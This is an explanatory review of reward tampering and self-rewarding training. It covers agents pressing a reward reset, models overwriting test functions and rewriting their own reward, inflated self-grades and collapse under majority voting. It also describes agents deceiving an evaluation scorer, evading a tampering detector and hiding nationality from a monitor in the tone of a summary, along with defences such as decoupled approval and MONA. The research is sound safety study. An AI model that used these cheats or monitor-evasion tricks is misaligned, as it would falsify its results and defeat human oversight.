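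Agents showed signs of a reinforcing loop early in training. After 200,000 steps with normalisation, they were pressing the reset on 25 per cent of steps with slow needs and 71 per cent with fast ones. Those shares later fell to 6 and 27 per cent. A plausible reason is that the loop limits itself, since pressing the reset again when the needs are already near zero earns almost no reward.

It is less clear why the agents never went on to learn the task. Metoyer suggests, though the experiments did not test this, that a nearly random agent presses the reset so often that its needs stay low without any skill. The agents collected 93 to 96 per cent of the maximum need reward. Only reaching the goal could still increase their reward by much, but such an agent seldom reaches it, and the frequent small changes in need reward may have masked the rare large reward for doing so. The training records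 fit this account. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, half of them within about 27,000 steps. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only 7 had made measurable progress before declining. Most had never learned the task, so tampering did not displace an existing skill.

Another possible cause is the entropy bonus, which had a coefficient of 0.01 in every run. The agents that failed chose actions almost at random, and a smaller bonus might have let them settle on a better policy.

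Some agents failed without any reset action. When needs grew quickly in DoorKey, many agents learned to drop the key and pick it up repeatedly. No agent did this persistently at a growth rate of 1/160, but 9 of 20 did at 1/40 and 18 of 20 at 1/30, all with normalisation. This is ordinary reward hacking, because the agent gets relief through events in the world. At the fastest growth rate, agents that did this lost between 1.27 and 1.54 per episode on the need reward, because their other two needs went unmet. The habit appeared only briefly in KeyCorridor.

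### Charging for the reset

Metoyer next subtracted a fixed amount from the reward each time an agent used the reset. These runs used DoorKey with slow needs and normalisation.

| Price per press | Runs that solved the task | Median share of steps on the reset | Success rate averaged over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 60% |
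| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 82% |
| No reset action | 20 of 20 | – | 90% |

With a penalty of 0.1 for each press of the reset, agents again solved the task in every run, although they learned more slowly than with no reset. An agent that pressed the reset at random would lose about 9 over a full episode, twelve times the most that the need reward can give. Metoyer had predicted that only 3 of the 20 agents would solve the task at that penalty. Penalties between 0.01 and 0.1 remain untested, so the point at which the change occurs is unknown. In a simplified version of the grid, the ideal policy stops pressing at a penalty of 0.0114.

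A penalty for tampering works only on actions that the designers have already identified as tampering, and they could often remove those actions instead. More generally, a cap on the reward limits what an ideal agent could gain by tampering, but doesn't guarantee that a real learner will do its task.

That finding comes from a single author, two small grids and one learning algorithm, whose settings hardly varied. The reset was always within reach and usually carried no penalty, which would be an odd design for a real system. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four rounds of experiments and reported all of them, including the 9 of 23 hypotheses that failed. This makes selective reporting less likely, though readers must rely on Metoyer's account of when most of the predictions were written. The cap follows from the formula and holds for any policy. The comparison with solving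 is weaker, because Metoyer made it after the experiments, on a sample of layouts, and used solutions based on the whole grid, while the agents saw only part of it.

The follow-up *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) addressed some of these weaknesses. Metoyer published a timestamped plan for the main tests before running them. This time an automated search adjusted twelve numbers in the reward formula and selected a version that helped agents learn. When agents then trained in DoorKey with that reward and a free reset, their average success rate over training fell from 83 to 14 per cent, lower than with the task reward alone. The search had been run without a reset, so it did not test whether a reward would still work with one.

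### Rare tampering after practice at cheating

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether practice at gaming tasks would lead language models to tamper with their reward. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), the experiment trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them a new task in which they could rewrite their own reward function. Some did, although nobody had trained them to, but in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. Further training on behaviour without gaming did not eliminate the tampering, nor did training the models to be harmless.

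Training had reinforced cheating in the earlier tasks but had not rewarded rewriting the reward function, so these were isolated acts rather than a self-reinforcing loop. If training does reward tampering, even a rate below 1 per cent can matter a great deal. A learner with a 1 in 1,000 chance of tampering on each attempt has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in its first 1,000 attempts.

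Uuk and colleagues reassessed this experiment in a review of 19 studies. Three of the reviewers independently judged whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property in question and would apply outside the laboratory. Denison's study received "proceed with caution" on all three counts. Based on this study and another, in which reasoning models exploited loopholes in their tasks, the reviewers called the evidence on reward hacking "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is.

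The reviewers' main reservation is that the sequence of gameable tasks was artificial, and ordinary training might never produce one. They also found that a stricter rater could reasonably downgrade the evidence to "speculative". The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about newer models. The reviewers rightly treat the failure of the two remedies as important, because a low rate is less reassuring if developers can't reduce it to zero.

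### When training rewards the tampering

Wu and Tang (2026) give a clear example of the loop in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to solve programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it also passed all the tests. The models had permission to overwrite the function that ran the tests, but no prompt suggested doing so.

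The same pattern occurred in both models with each of five random seeds:

- For about the first 10 steps of training, many answers replaced the tests. They usually failed, because the new tests contained real checks that the model's own program could not pass.
- Until about step 25, the models mostly wrote ordinary solutions, but they seldom solved the problems.
- After that they returned to replacing the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail. This soon became the dominant strategy.

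Wu and Tang call the first stage "failed hacking", but it may not have been an attempt to cheat. Programmers often write tests alongside their code, and a model that had learned this habit could overwrite the test function for that reason alone. The last stage is harder to explain this way, because the replacement tests checked nothing and each success earned the same reward as a correct program.

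Wu and Tang used GRPO, which scores each attempt against its group's average reward. Suppose that in a group of ten attempts, one successfully replaces the tests and the other nine compile but fail. The average reward is 0.8, and the tampering attempt earns 2.7 more than that. If five of those nine had solved the problem honestly, the average would be 2.3, and the tampering attempt would earn only 1.2 more. The feedback loop should therefore be stronger when honest success is rare.

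The experiments are consistent with this. Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly and never returned to tampering, while Llama solved fewer of them and did return. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could influence each update, and the lower they set the limit, the sooner tampering took over. So in this setting, whether the loop started depended partly on how hard the problems were, even though access to the tests stayed the same.

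They then looked for a way to break the loop from within training. They compared the models' internal activity on pairs of everyday sentences that differed only in whether someone took an illegitimate shortcut. The average difference gave them a "shortcut" score for any attempt. Within the training data, a randomly chosen tampering attempt had a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one about 97 per cent of the time. Comparable scores for properties such as formality did little better than chance. In one version of their remedy, the reward *r* becomes

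*r*′ = *r* − 2 × max(*z*, 0)

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's shortcut score exceeds the group's average. They report that changing the reward suppressed tampering more reliably than removing the shortcut signal from the model's activity while it wrote.

The formula depends on catching the behaviour early. Imagine that every tampering attempt gets the same high shortcut score and every other attempt the same low one. If one attempt in ten tampers, its *z* is 3, and the penalty of 6 wipes out the reward of 3.5. If half the attempts tamper, *z* is only 1, and tampering still earns 1.5 compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. There is also a risk that training will favour forms of tampering that the score does not detect, as happened with the filter that Williams and colleagues tested. Wu and Tang acknowledge that developers would normally find it simpler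 to take away permission to edit the tests. (A model whose own grades determine its reward has no such permission to lose.)

### What else the training changes

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar loop in a more realistic setting. They gave a language model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to develop its products. One cheat made the program exit before any test could fail, in a way that registered as success. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected, because cheating earned reward.

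It also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. In separate tests, it pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely disappeared, which suggests that the context in which cheating is rewarded affects what else the model learns from it.

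The cheating in this experiment reinforced itself, but the experiment did not show that its side effects, sabotage and pretence, did the same. The researchers also supplied the knowledge of the cheats and chose tasks where they worked, so the results can't show how often ordinary training leads to the same outcome. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, argues more generally that repeated training against a flawed evaluator can turn a trick that works on one task into a broader habit of seeking whatever the evaluator rewards.

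Tampering can also persist without any change to the network. Some agents improve themselves by editing their *harness*, the code around a language model that gives it tools and runs its tests. As *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out, later versions inherit these edits, so one corrupted test can affect every version that follows, and further edits can build on it. A bad record in an agent's memory influences later tasks in a similar way, but a corrupted test is also used to score the work. The feedback loop amplifies the tampering only if the false scores lead the agent to keep more edits of the same kind.

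In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR and Redwood Research found that the agents took a strong interest in the evaluation's scorer and tried to deceive it, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. This finding establishes attempted tampering but doesn't explain how the agents came to do it. METR has since called for investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

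## Systems that grade their own outputs

The agents that tampered with their reward had to do something besides their task, such as pressing a reset or overwriting a test. A model whose own judgement is its reward has no need to. It gives a verdict on its work anyway, and a more generous verdict earns more. The method also resembles retraining a model on its own outputs, because no outside information enters the loop. Developers use it mainly because human ratings and answer keys are expensive, and they turn the model's judgement into a reward in several ways:

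| What the model does | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| Grades its answer | A high grade |
| Scores several of its own answers | Being the answer with the best score |
| Answers the same question many times | Matching the commonest answer |
| Answers and measures its confidence | Giving its own words a high probability |

### Grading a single answer

Africa and Ting worked out a condition under which controlling the reward beats doing the task. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that some action earns 1 in every situation, and that an honest attempt earns on average at most *r*, which is below 1. Taking the certain reward for ever is worth 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount. One honest attempt followed by the best possible behaviour is worth at most *r* + γ / (1 − γ). The certain reward is therefore better by at least

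1 / (1 − γ) − *r* − γ / (1 − γ) = 1 − *r*

which is positive whatever γ is. A short-sighted agent would not spend several unrewarded steps on tampering, but short-sightedness offers no protection here, because a high grade takes no longer to write than a low one.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. In the first version of the training, the reward was an outside score and the model did not grade its answer. In the second, the model graded its answer, but the reward was still the outside score. In the third, the model's grade was the reward. The second and third versions used the same grading prompt, so comparing them shows the effect of using the grade as the reward.

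When Llama's own grade was its reward, it earned about 0.95 for its summaries, although their measured accuracy was about 0.05. When an outside score was the reward and Llama gave no grade, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The average grade exceeded accuracy by up to 0.92 for summaries and by about 0.20 for film reviews. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks, but Mistral still got 75 per cent of its sums right while inflating its grades. Both outcomes are possible because a good answer graded 1 earns the same reward as a useless one graded 1.

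Separating the grade from the reward reduced the excess for summaries to about 0.55 and nearly eliminated it for the other two tasks. Some overconfidence was likely to remain, because this version did not reward accurate grades either. A model that gave every summary 0.8 would receive the same reward as one that graded carefully. The 0.55 figure may also overstate the problem. The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures how much of its wording a summary shares with a reference summary, and a good one-sentence summary may share little. The difference between the two versions is more informative than either figure alone.

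The runs lasted 500 rounds, too few to show whether accuracy would eventually recover. Llama's arithmetic seemed to improve slightly at the end, but chance could explain the change. There is little reason to expect a recovery, because training subtracted a running average from each reward. Once every grade is 1, that difference is zero, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from.

Sincere grading would not fully solve the problem either on an ambiguous task such as summarising, since the model might improve its summaries to suit its own preferences rather than its readers'. Having two models grade each other would remove the direct link between a grade and the grader's reward, but each could still learn to write whatever the other overrates. Africa and Ting add that a more capable model might inflate its grades even if they had no effect on its reward, for example to influence whether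 its developers deploy it.

### Ranking answers and training on the winners

Inflating every grade equally does no harm if developers use the grades only to compare answers to the same question, because the order stays the same. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used such comparisons in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of scoring answers in line with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new question and scored each answer three times, out of 5. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores became a pair for DPO, the preference training that amplified traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments. The retrained model repeated the process.

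Before it trained on its own rankings, the model won 9.9 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 judged the comparisons. Two rounds of training on its own rankings raised the win rate to 15.4 and then 20.4 per cent. Mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

Because the same network answers and judges, training it to answer also changes how it judges. Yuan and colleagues reported that its judgement improved along with its answers. But in a later test in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a self-rewarding model's agreement with human raters fell from 63.0 per cent after one round to 61.5 per cent after four. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), that paper proposes to address this by having the model also evaluate its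 own evaluations and train on the results. This gives the model some training in judging, but the information still comes from the model itself.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, separated the harm done by bad verdicts from the harm done by a changing judge. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to give safe answers, using GPT-5's judgments as the standard, and reversed some of the model's verdicts on its own answers. They let the judge change along with the model in some runs and kept it frozen in others. The first round was the same in both. The table shows changes in answer quality in percentage points.

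| Judge's initial agreement with GPT-5 | First round | Rounds 2 and 3, changing judge | Rounds 2 and 3, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.1% | −0.5 | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 17.0% | −29.5 | −48.8 | −6.0 |

When the judge agreed with GPT-5 72.1 per cent of the time, its bad verdicts did little damage in the first round, so a check at that point would have found hardly anything wrong. Almost all the later damage came from letting the judge change. With no reversed verdicts, the judge agreed with GPT-5 84.8 per cent of the time, and quality rose from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent over three rounds. The tipping point for this model and task was therefore around 80 per cent agreement, but it varies. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B fell from 88.6 to 45.4 per cent even with no reversed verdicts.

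### Judges that favour their own text

Language models often rate their own text more highly than other judges do. This bias is hard to measure, because a model may prefer its own answer simply because it is better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank each model gave its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges gave it. Every model ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer made the bias about 8 per cent smaller, so concealing the names does very little to prevent it.

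*UDA* (2025) found that judges' preference for their own outputs ranged from −38 to +90 per cent across models on one set of questions, so some judges underrated themselves.

When a model ranks only its own answers, a general preference for its own text doesn't affect the ranking because it raises all their scores equally, but a preference for its most typical answers does. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work linking self-preference to how probable the judge finds a text. If that connection also holds among a model's own answers, self-ranking will favour typical answers and reduce variety from round to round. Repeated self-editing may have a similar effect. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) cites experiments in which self-editing made text more fluent but strengthened the model's preference for its own work.

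### Agreeing with the majority

For questions with a short final answer, a vote can replace the judge. The model answers the same question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. If the model gives the correct answer, A, 30 per cent of the time, and the wrong answers B and C 45 and 25 per cent of the time, the reward goes to B.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if a penalty of strength β holds each update close to the current model, the ideal update multiplies the odds of the commonest answer by *e*^(1/β). This is the selection formula from repeated retraining, with *k* = *e*^(1/β). With *k* = 2, the percentages change as follows:

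| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the commonest answer | 45 | 62 | 77 | 87 | 96 |
| Accuracy, with B commonest | 30 | 21 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| Accuracy, had A started at 45 and B at 30 | 45 | 62 | 77 | 87 | 96 |

The reward rises in exactly the same way whether the model is getting better or worse, so nobody could tell which is happening by watching the reward. Each update in real training moves only part of this distance, but He and colleagues prove that training ends in the same place as long as the most common answer stays the same and becomes more common with each update.

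On a single question, self-training helps if the right answer is already the model's most common answer, even if the model gives it less than half the time. With only two possible answers, the tipping point is 50 per cent. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that this point is unstable, so a model slightly above it moves towards always being right, and one slightly below it moves towards always being wrong.

If training on one question didn't affect a model's answers to others, training on its own majority votes could only make it more consistent. A model whose votes were right on 60 of 100 questions would end up answering those 60 correctly every time and the other 40 wrongly every time. He et al. found a similar pattern when they trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems, rewarding confidence. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident in its original answer, whether or not that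 answer was right.

### Why wrong votes can still help

When developers train a model on many problems together, the problems affect one another, and the model's majority votes can become more accurate. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an experiment in which the majority answers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent correct after training without an answer key.

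Their explanation is that each update combines many problems. In the models they measured, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's answers to it. Correct votes push the model in a shared direction, while wrong ones push it in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. Over *n* problems, the shared total grows in proportion to *n*, but the unrelated total only in proportion to √*n*. If the unrelated part of each push is five times as large as the shared part, the totals are equal over 25 problems, and the shared total is ten times as large over 2,500.

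Wilson and colleagues tested this by deliberately giving a model wrong labels. The average update weakened but kept its direction when they reversed 30 per cent of the correct labels at random, and lost its direction when they chose the same share by a rule based on answer length. In five models, updates based on votes pointed the same way as updates based on correct answers, within the margin of error, but training on correct answers still produced the better final model.

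The pushes towards a wrong answer do not cancel if the model can use that answer for every problem, and giving the same answer to every question is the surest way to win every vote. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) describe a model that learned to do this. At first, training on votes worked about as well as training on correct answers and roughly doubled the original model's accuracy. On the hardest of three sets of maths problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question.

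*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training on votes, a small Qwen model answered "0" both to a question about the mass of sugar in a solution and to one about the speed of a wheel. Both times, it had worked out the right answer in its reasoning. Every attempt gave 0, so 0 won the vote and every attempt earned the full reward.

Grading a model's answers by a vote among its own attempts fits the definition of wireheading quite well, since the model produces all the votes that determine which answer counts as correct. A single attempt can hardly change the result, but training can because it changes all the attempts together.

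### Rewarding confidence

A model can also earn its reward from a single answer by being confident in it. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) both report that this improved reasoning with no other feedback. In the version analysed in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward is log π(*y*), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer *y*. If a penalty of strength β again holds the new model close to the current one, the best policy is

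π′(*y*) ∝ π(*y*) exp(log π(*y*) / β) = π(*y*)^(1 + 1/β)

This has the same effect as retraining on samples taken at a lower temperature. With β = 4, for example, the exponent is 1.25, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.8. The model improves only if its more probable answers were already better.

The reward formula affects how the loop fails. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At 0.9 per token, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35 per cent and a hundred-token answer 0.003 per cent, so the reward favours very short answers. Averaging over tokens avoids this but encourages the model to pad its answer with predictable repetition. Both problems appeared when He and colleagues compared four confidence rewards with majority voting. Voting and one of the confidence measures lasted longest, but accuracy eventually fell under all five rewards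 and nearly all the settings they tried. With the most stable settings, accuracy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

### Delaying or preventing collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues suggest regularly testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers and keeping the version that does best. This still requires an answer key, but a much smaller one than ordinary training needs.

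Training on fewer problems also helps. In 600-step experiments, He and colleagues found that training collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. Training on a set of 32 problems whose votes were almost all wrong even improved results on other problems. They suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing its general behaviour much. The method is therefore better suited to brief training on a particular set of problems than to long training.

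Other remedies take the votes from a different source. One version of *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version of it, and *Co-RL* has several models supply labels for one another. These methods can filter out an error only if it does not occur in every phrasing or every model. Models with similar training may well share mistakes, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with shared biases tend to produce redundant agreement when they debate one another.

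Rewarding variety can prevent collapse, but it works best if it starts early. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) tested this on a small model that answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. In some settings, a bonus large enough to prevent collapse in a model that still gave varied answers was too small to restore variety in one that had already collapsed onto one letter.

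### Tests and proof checkers

An outside check avoids the problem of a changing grader. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a proof checker such as Lean applies the same rules no matter how the model changes. He et al. consider such checks the more promising way to train models without human labels, because the reward is not limited by the model's existing judgments.

They also tested self-grading on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check with arithmetic. The model wrote solutions, then judged them in response to a separate prompt. After about 200 training steps, when the model seemed to be exploiting its own judging, its verdicts became less accurate, but their accuracy recovered and the model's true success rate kept rising. He and colleagues class this as an external reward, which is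 debatable because the model still produced the verdicts. The result suggests that self-grading can work when checking is much easier than solving. By contrast, Tayal and colleagues describe a case where a model's criticism of its own work fails because the critic has the same blind spots as the writer.

Real test suites are less dependable than arithmetic. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) points out that tests for large software projects may be missing or unreliable, and even a small error rate matters on hard problems. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and 1 per cent of the model's programs are correct. Out of 1,000 programs, about 10 correct ones and 50 wrong ones will pass. Most of the reward then goes to wrong programs, and if they all exploit the same gap in the tests, training will make that exploit more common.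 The tests are also little use if the model can edit them, as Wu and Tang's experiment showed.

A proof checker is much stricter, but it checks only whether a proof establishes a formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement matches the original question. If, for example, a translation mistake makes the statement assume that a number is both above and below zero, any conclusion follows, and the checker will accept a worthless proof.

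Many tasks, such as summarising or giving advice, have no check like a compiler, so developers have to rely on human readers or other models. Africa and Ting found the most inflated grades on summarising.

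## Separating feedback from the actions it judges

A system may be able to influence the people or models that judge its work. Outside data and restarts limit how far that influence can build up over many rounds of training. Several other designs still let the system influence the judge, but they change which action a score counts towards, or which reward function evaluates a plan, so that corrupting the feedback no longer benefits the system.

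### Asking about a different action

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues proposed one such design in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). A supervisor rates actions by how good they would be in the long run. Because this rating, the *approval*, already takes later consequences into account, the learner only tries to maximise approval at the current step. In each situation *s*, it does the following:

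1. It draws an action *a* from its policy and takes it.
2. It draws an action *k* from the same policy, independently of *a*, and asks the supervisor about *k*.
3. It receives the approval of *k*, which the effects of *a* may have corrupted.
4. It uses this feedback to make *k* more or less likely, and learns nothing about *a*.

In ordinary approval training, the learner asks about the action it has just taken, so *k* and *a* are the same.

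Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose "work" or "tamper". The supervisor's approval is 1 for work and 0 for tampering, but tampering adds 10 to all feedback. Four combinations are then equally likely:

| Action taken | Action asked about | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

In ordinary training, the action taken is always the action judged, so work receives 1, tampering receives 10, and training reinforces tampering. Decoupled training includes all four combinations of action taken and action judged. Work then receives 6 on average and tampering 5, and the difference of 1 is the true difference in approval. If the policy tampered 90 per cent of the time, the averages would be 10 and 9, still 1 apart.

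The general proof is short. Let δ(*s*, *k*) be the true approval and *c* the amount that the action taken adds to the feedback. The average policy-gradient update is proportional to

E[(δ(*s*, *k*) + *c*) ∇log π(*k* | *s*)] = E[δ(*s*, *k*) ∇log π(*k* | *s*)] + E[*c*] × E[∇log π(*k* | *s*)]

where E means an average and ∇log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction in which the network's weights must move to make *k* more likely. The last term splits into a product because *c* does not depend on *k*. Its second factor is always zero:

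E[∇log π(*k* | *s*)] = Σ π(*k* | *s*) ∇log π(*k* | *s*) = ∇ Σ π(*k* | *s*) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so a bias that favours every action equally cancels out on average. The learner's average update is then the same as it would have been with undistorted feedback.

Individual updates still contain the corruption. In the example, feedback about work jumps between 1 and 11, and feedback about tampering between 0 and 10. If the policy were held fixed, the learner would need about 400 answers before the true difference of 1 was twice the typical error. It would need only one answer about each action if the feedback were uncorrupted.

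### When tampering praises itself

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount whichever action the learner asks about. Suppose instead that tampering adds 10 only to feedback about tampering. For example, a personal assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is helpful, which would raise only the user's rating of persuasion. If the learner is equally likely to take either action, feedback now averages 1 for work and 5 for tampering, so decoupled training also reinforces tampering.

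Even then, decoupling helps if tampering is rare. The learner gets the inflated score only when it tampers and asks about tampering at the same step. If it tampers with probability *p*, the average feedback about tampering is 10*p*, which is below the 1 for work when *p* is under 10 per cent. A policy that starts below that threshold will on average tamper less and less, while one that starts above it will tamper more and more. Ordinary training has no such threshold, because every act of tampering earns 10. Uesato and colleagues suspect that rarity may protect decoupled learners in this way, but they leave this to future work.

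Some algorithms also need a correction. In a similar two-action problem, a decoupled Q-learner ended up preferring to tamper, although its question never affected its action. This happened because its policy changed over time. When the policy favoured tampering, the learner both tampered more and asked about tampering more, so those questions tended to coincide with inflated feedback. The correction is to weight each update by the inverse of the probability of asking that question, as in the policing example. Over 100 runs with random starting estimates, the corrected learner favoured the right action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs, the uncorrected learner in 15, and a learner without decoupling in none.

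### Rewards stored in movable blocks

For a more demanding test, the team used a simulated three-dimensional world that Kumar, Uesato and colleagues describe in *REALab* (2020). Most simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot touch. In REALab, the reward is the distance between two blocks in the same room as the agent. A program sets this distance, but the agent can change it by pushing or throwing the blocks. Moving the "offset" block falsifies only the next reading, while moving the "base" block falsifies all later readings.

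In the main task, the agent collected small apples worth 1 each and could open a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the reading differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. The approval came from a network that had learned the task with secure access to the true rewards. The network did not check for tampering.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
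|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards, read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure channel had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks but still did so in 6 per cent of episodes, so this is a reasonable estimate of the rate of accidental tampering. The decoupled policy-gradient learner disturbed the blocks at the same rate.

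Approval without decoupling already produced most of the improvement over ordinary rewards. Agents trained on approval did not seek out the blocks, but if they came across one while gathering apples, they threw it and then went back to gathering. Part of the improvement came from the approval itself, which was given by a network already able to do the task. Comparing approval with and without decoupling better isolates the effect of decoupling, since both used the same approval. Decoupling cut tampering from 18 to 6 per cent in one case and from 26 to 12 per cent in another. These figures are averages of only two runs, but tampering rates generally varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs.

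Decoupling made no visible difference in another task, where the network that gave approval had learned to disapprove of tampering. Tampering occurred in 68 per cent of episodes with ordinary rewards and in 1 to 3 per cent with any form of approval, decoupled or not.

The penalty for detected tampering failed because the agent learned to evade the detector, a neural network that had caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent, trained against the detector, learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without being detected. Like Metoyer's penalty on the reset button, this one covers only tampering that someone has already identified, whereas decoupled approval works without identifying any.

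The method needs a supervisor who can judge an action's consequences in advance, often for an action the learner will not take. In the experiments, a network did this over roughly 100 million steps. A person could not judge that many actions, and would find many of them hard to judge, such as turning one of a robot's joints by two degrees. Larger actions, such as "fetch the cup", are easier to judge, but Uesato and colleagues point out that one large action may contain a sequence of tampering.

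### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The agents that threw a block only when they happened to meet one illustrate what a short horizon can and cannot prevent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested this approach on language models in *MONA* (2025). The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If *rᵢ* is the reward at step *i* and *Aᵢ* is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, the two kinds of training maximise

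ordinary training: *rᵢ* + γ*rᵢ₊₁* + γ²*rᵢ₊₂* + …

MONA: *rᵢ* + *Aᵢ*

The approval term restores the incentive for work whose benefits come later, but only when the overseer can recognize the work's value. An agent trained this way gets no reward at one step for preparing a trick to use at the next.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Valid tests receive a reward of 1, whether they are thorough or trivial. The program then receives 0.5 if the tests are thorough and 1 if they are trivial. Ordinary training without discounting credits the test-writing step with the sum of both rewards, which is 1.5 for thorough tests and 2 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA credits that step with 1 in both cases, so it favours neither. If the overseer added 0.1 for thoroughness, MONA would favour thorough tests, but ordinary training would still favour trivial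 ones by 2 to 1.6.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Both kinds of training used the same rewards and differed only in whether the program's reward also reinforced the tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The pattern held over ten runs of each method. The team prompted the model to be a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave room for learning, and they believe this subtly affected what it learned.

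In another experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality, which perfectly predicted the correct decision in the artificial data. After ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries. One summary described a Welsh applicant's debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, the new summary included a warning that her margin was extremely low and needed careful consideration. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

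The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began, so the monitor may not have taught it to hide this information. They once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so that it favoured mentions of nationality, and the model still hid nationality.

The problem returns when approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. The model being trained soon learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. An overseer who relied on a prediction market could unknowingly cause the same failure if traders spotted the hidden signal and bet on a good result.

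MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised the test questions and printed the expected answers. Developers can choose smaller steps, but then they have more steps to judge.

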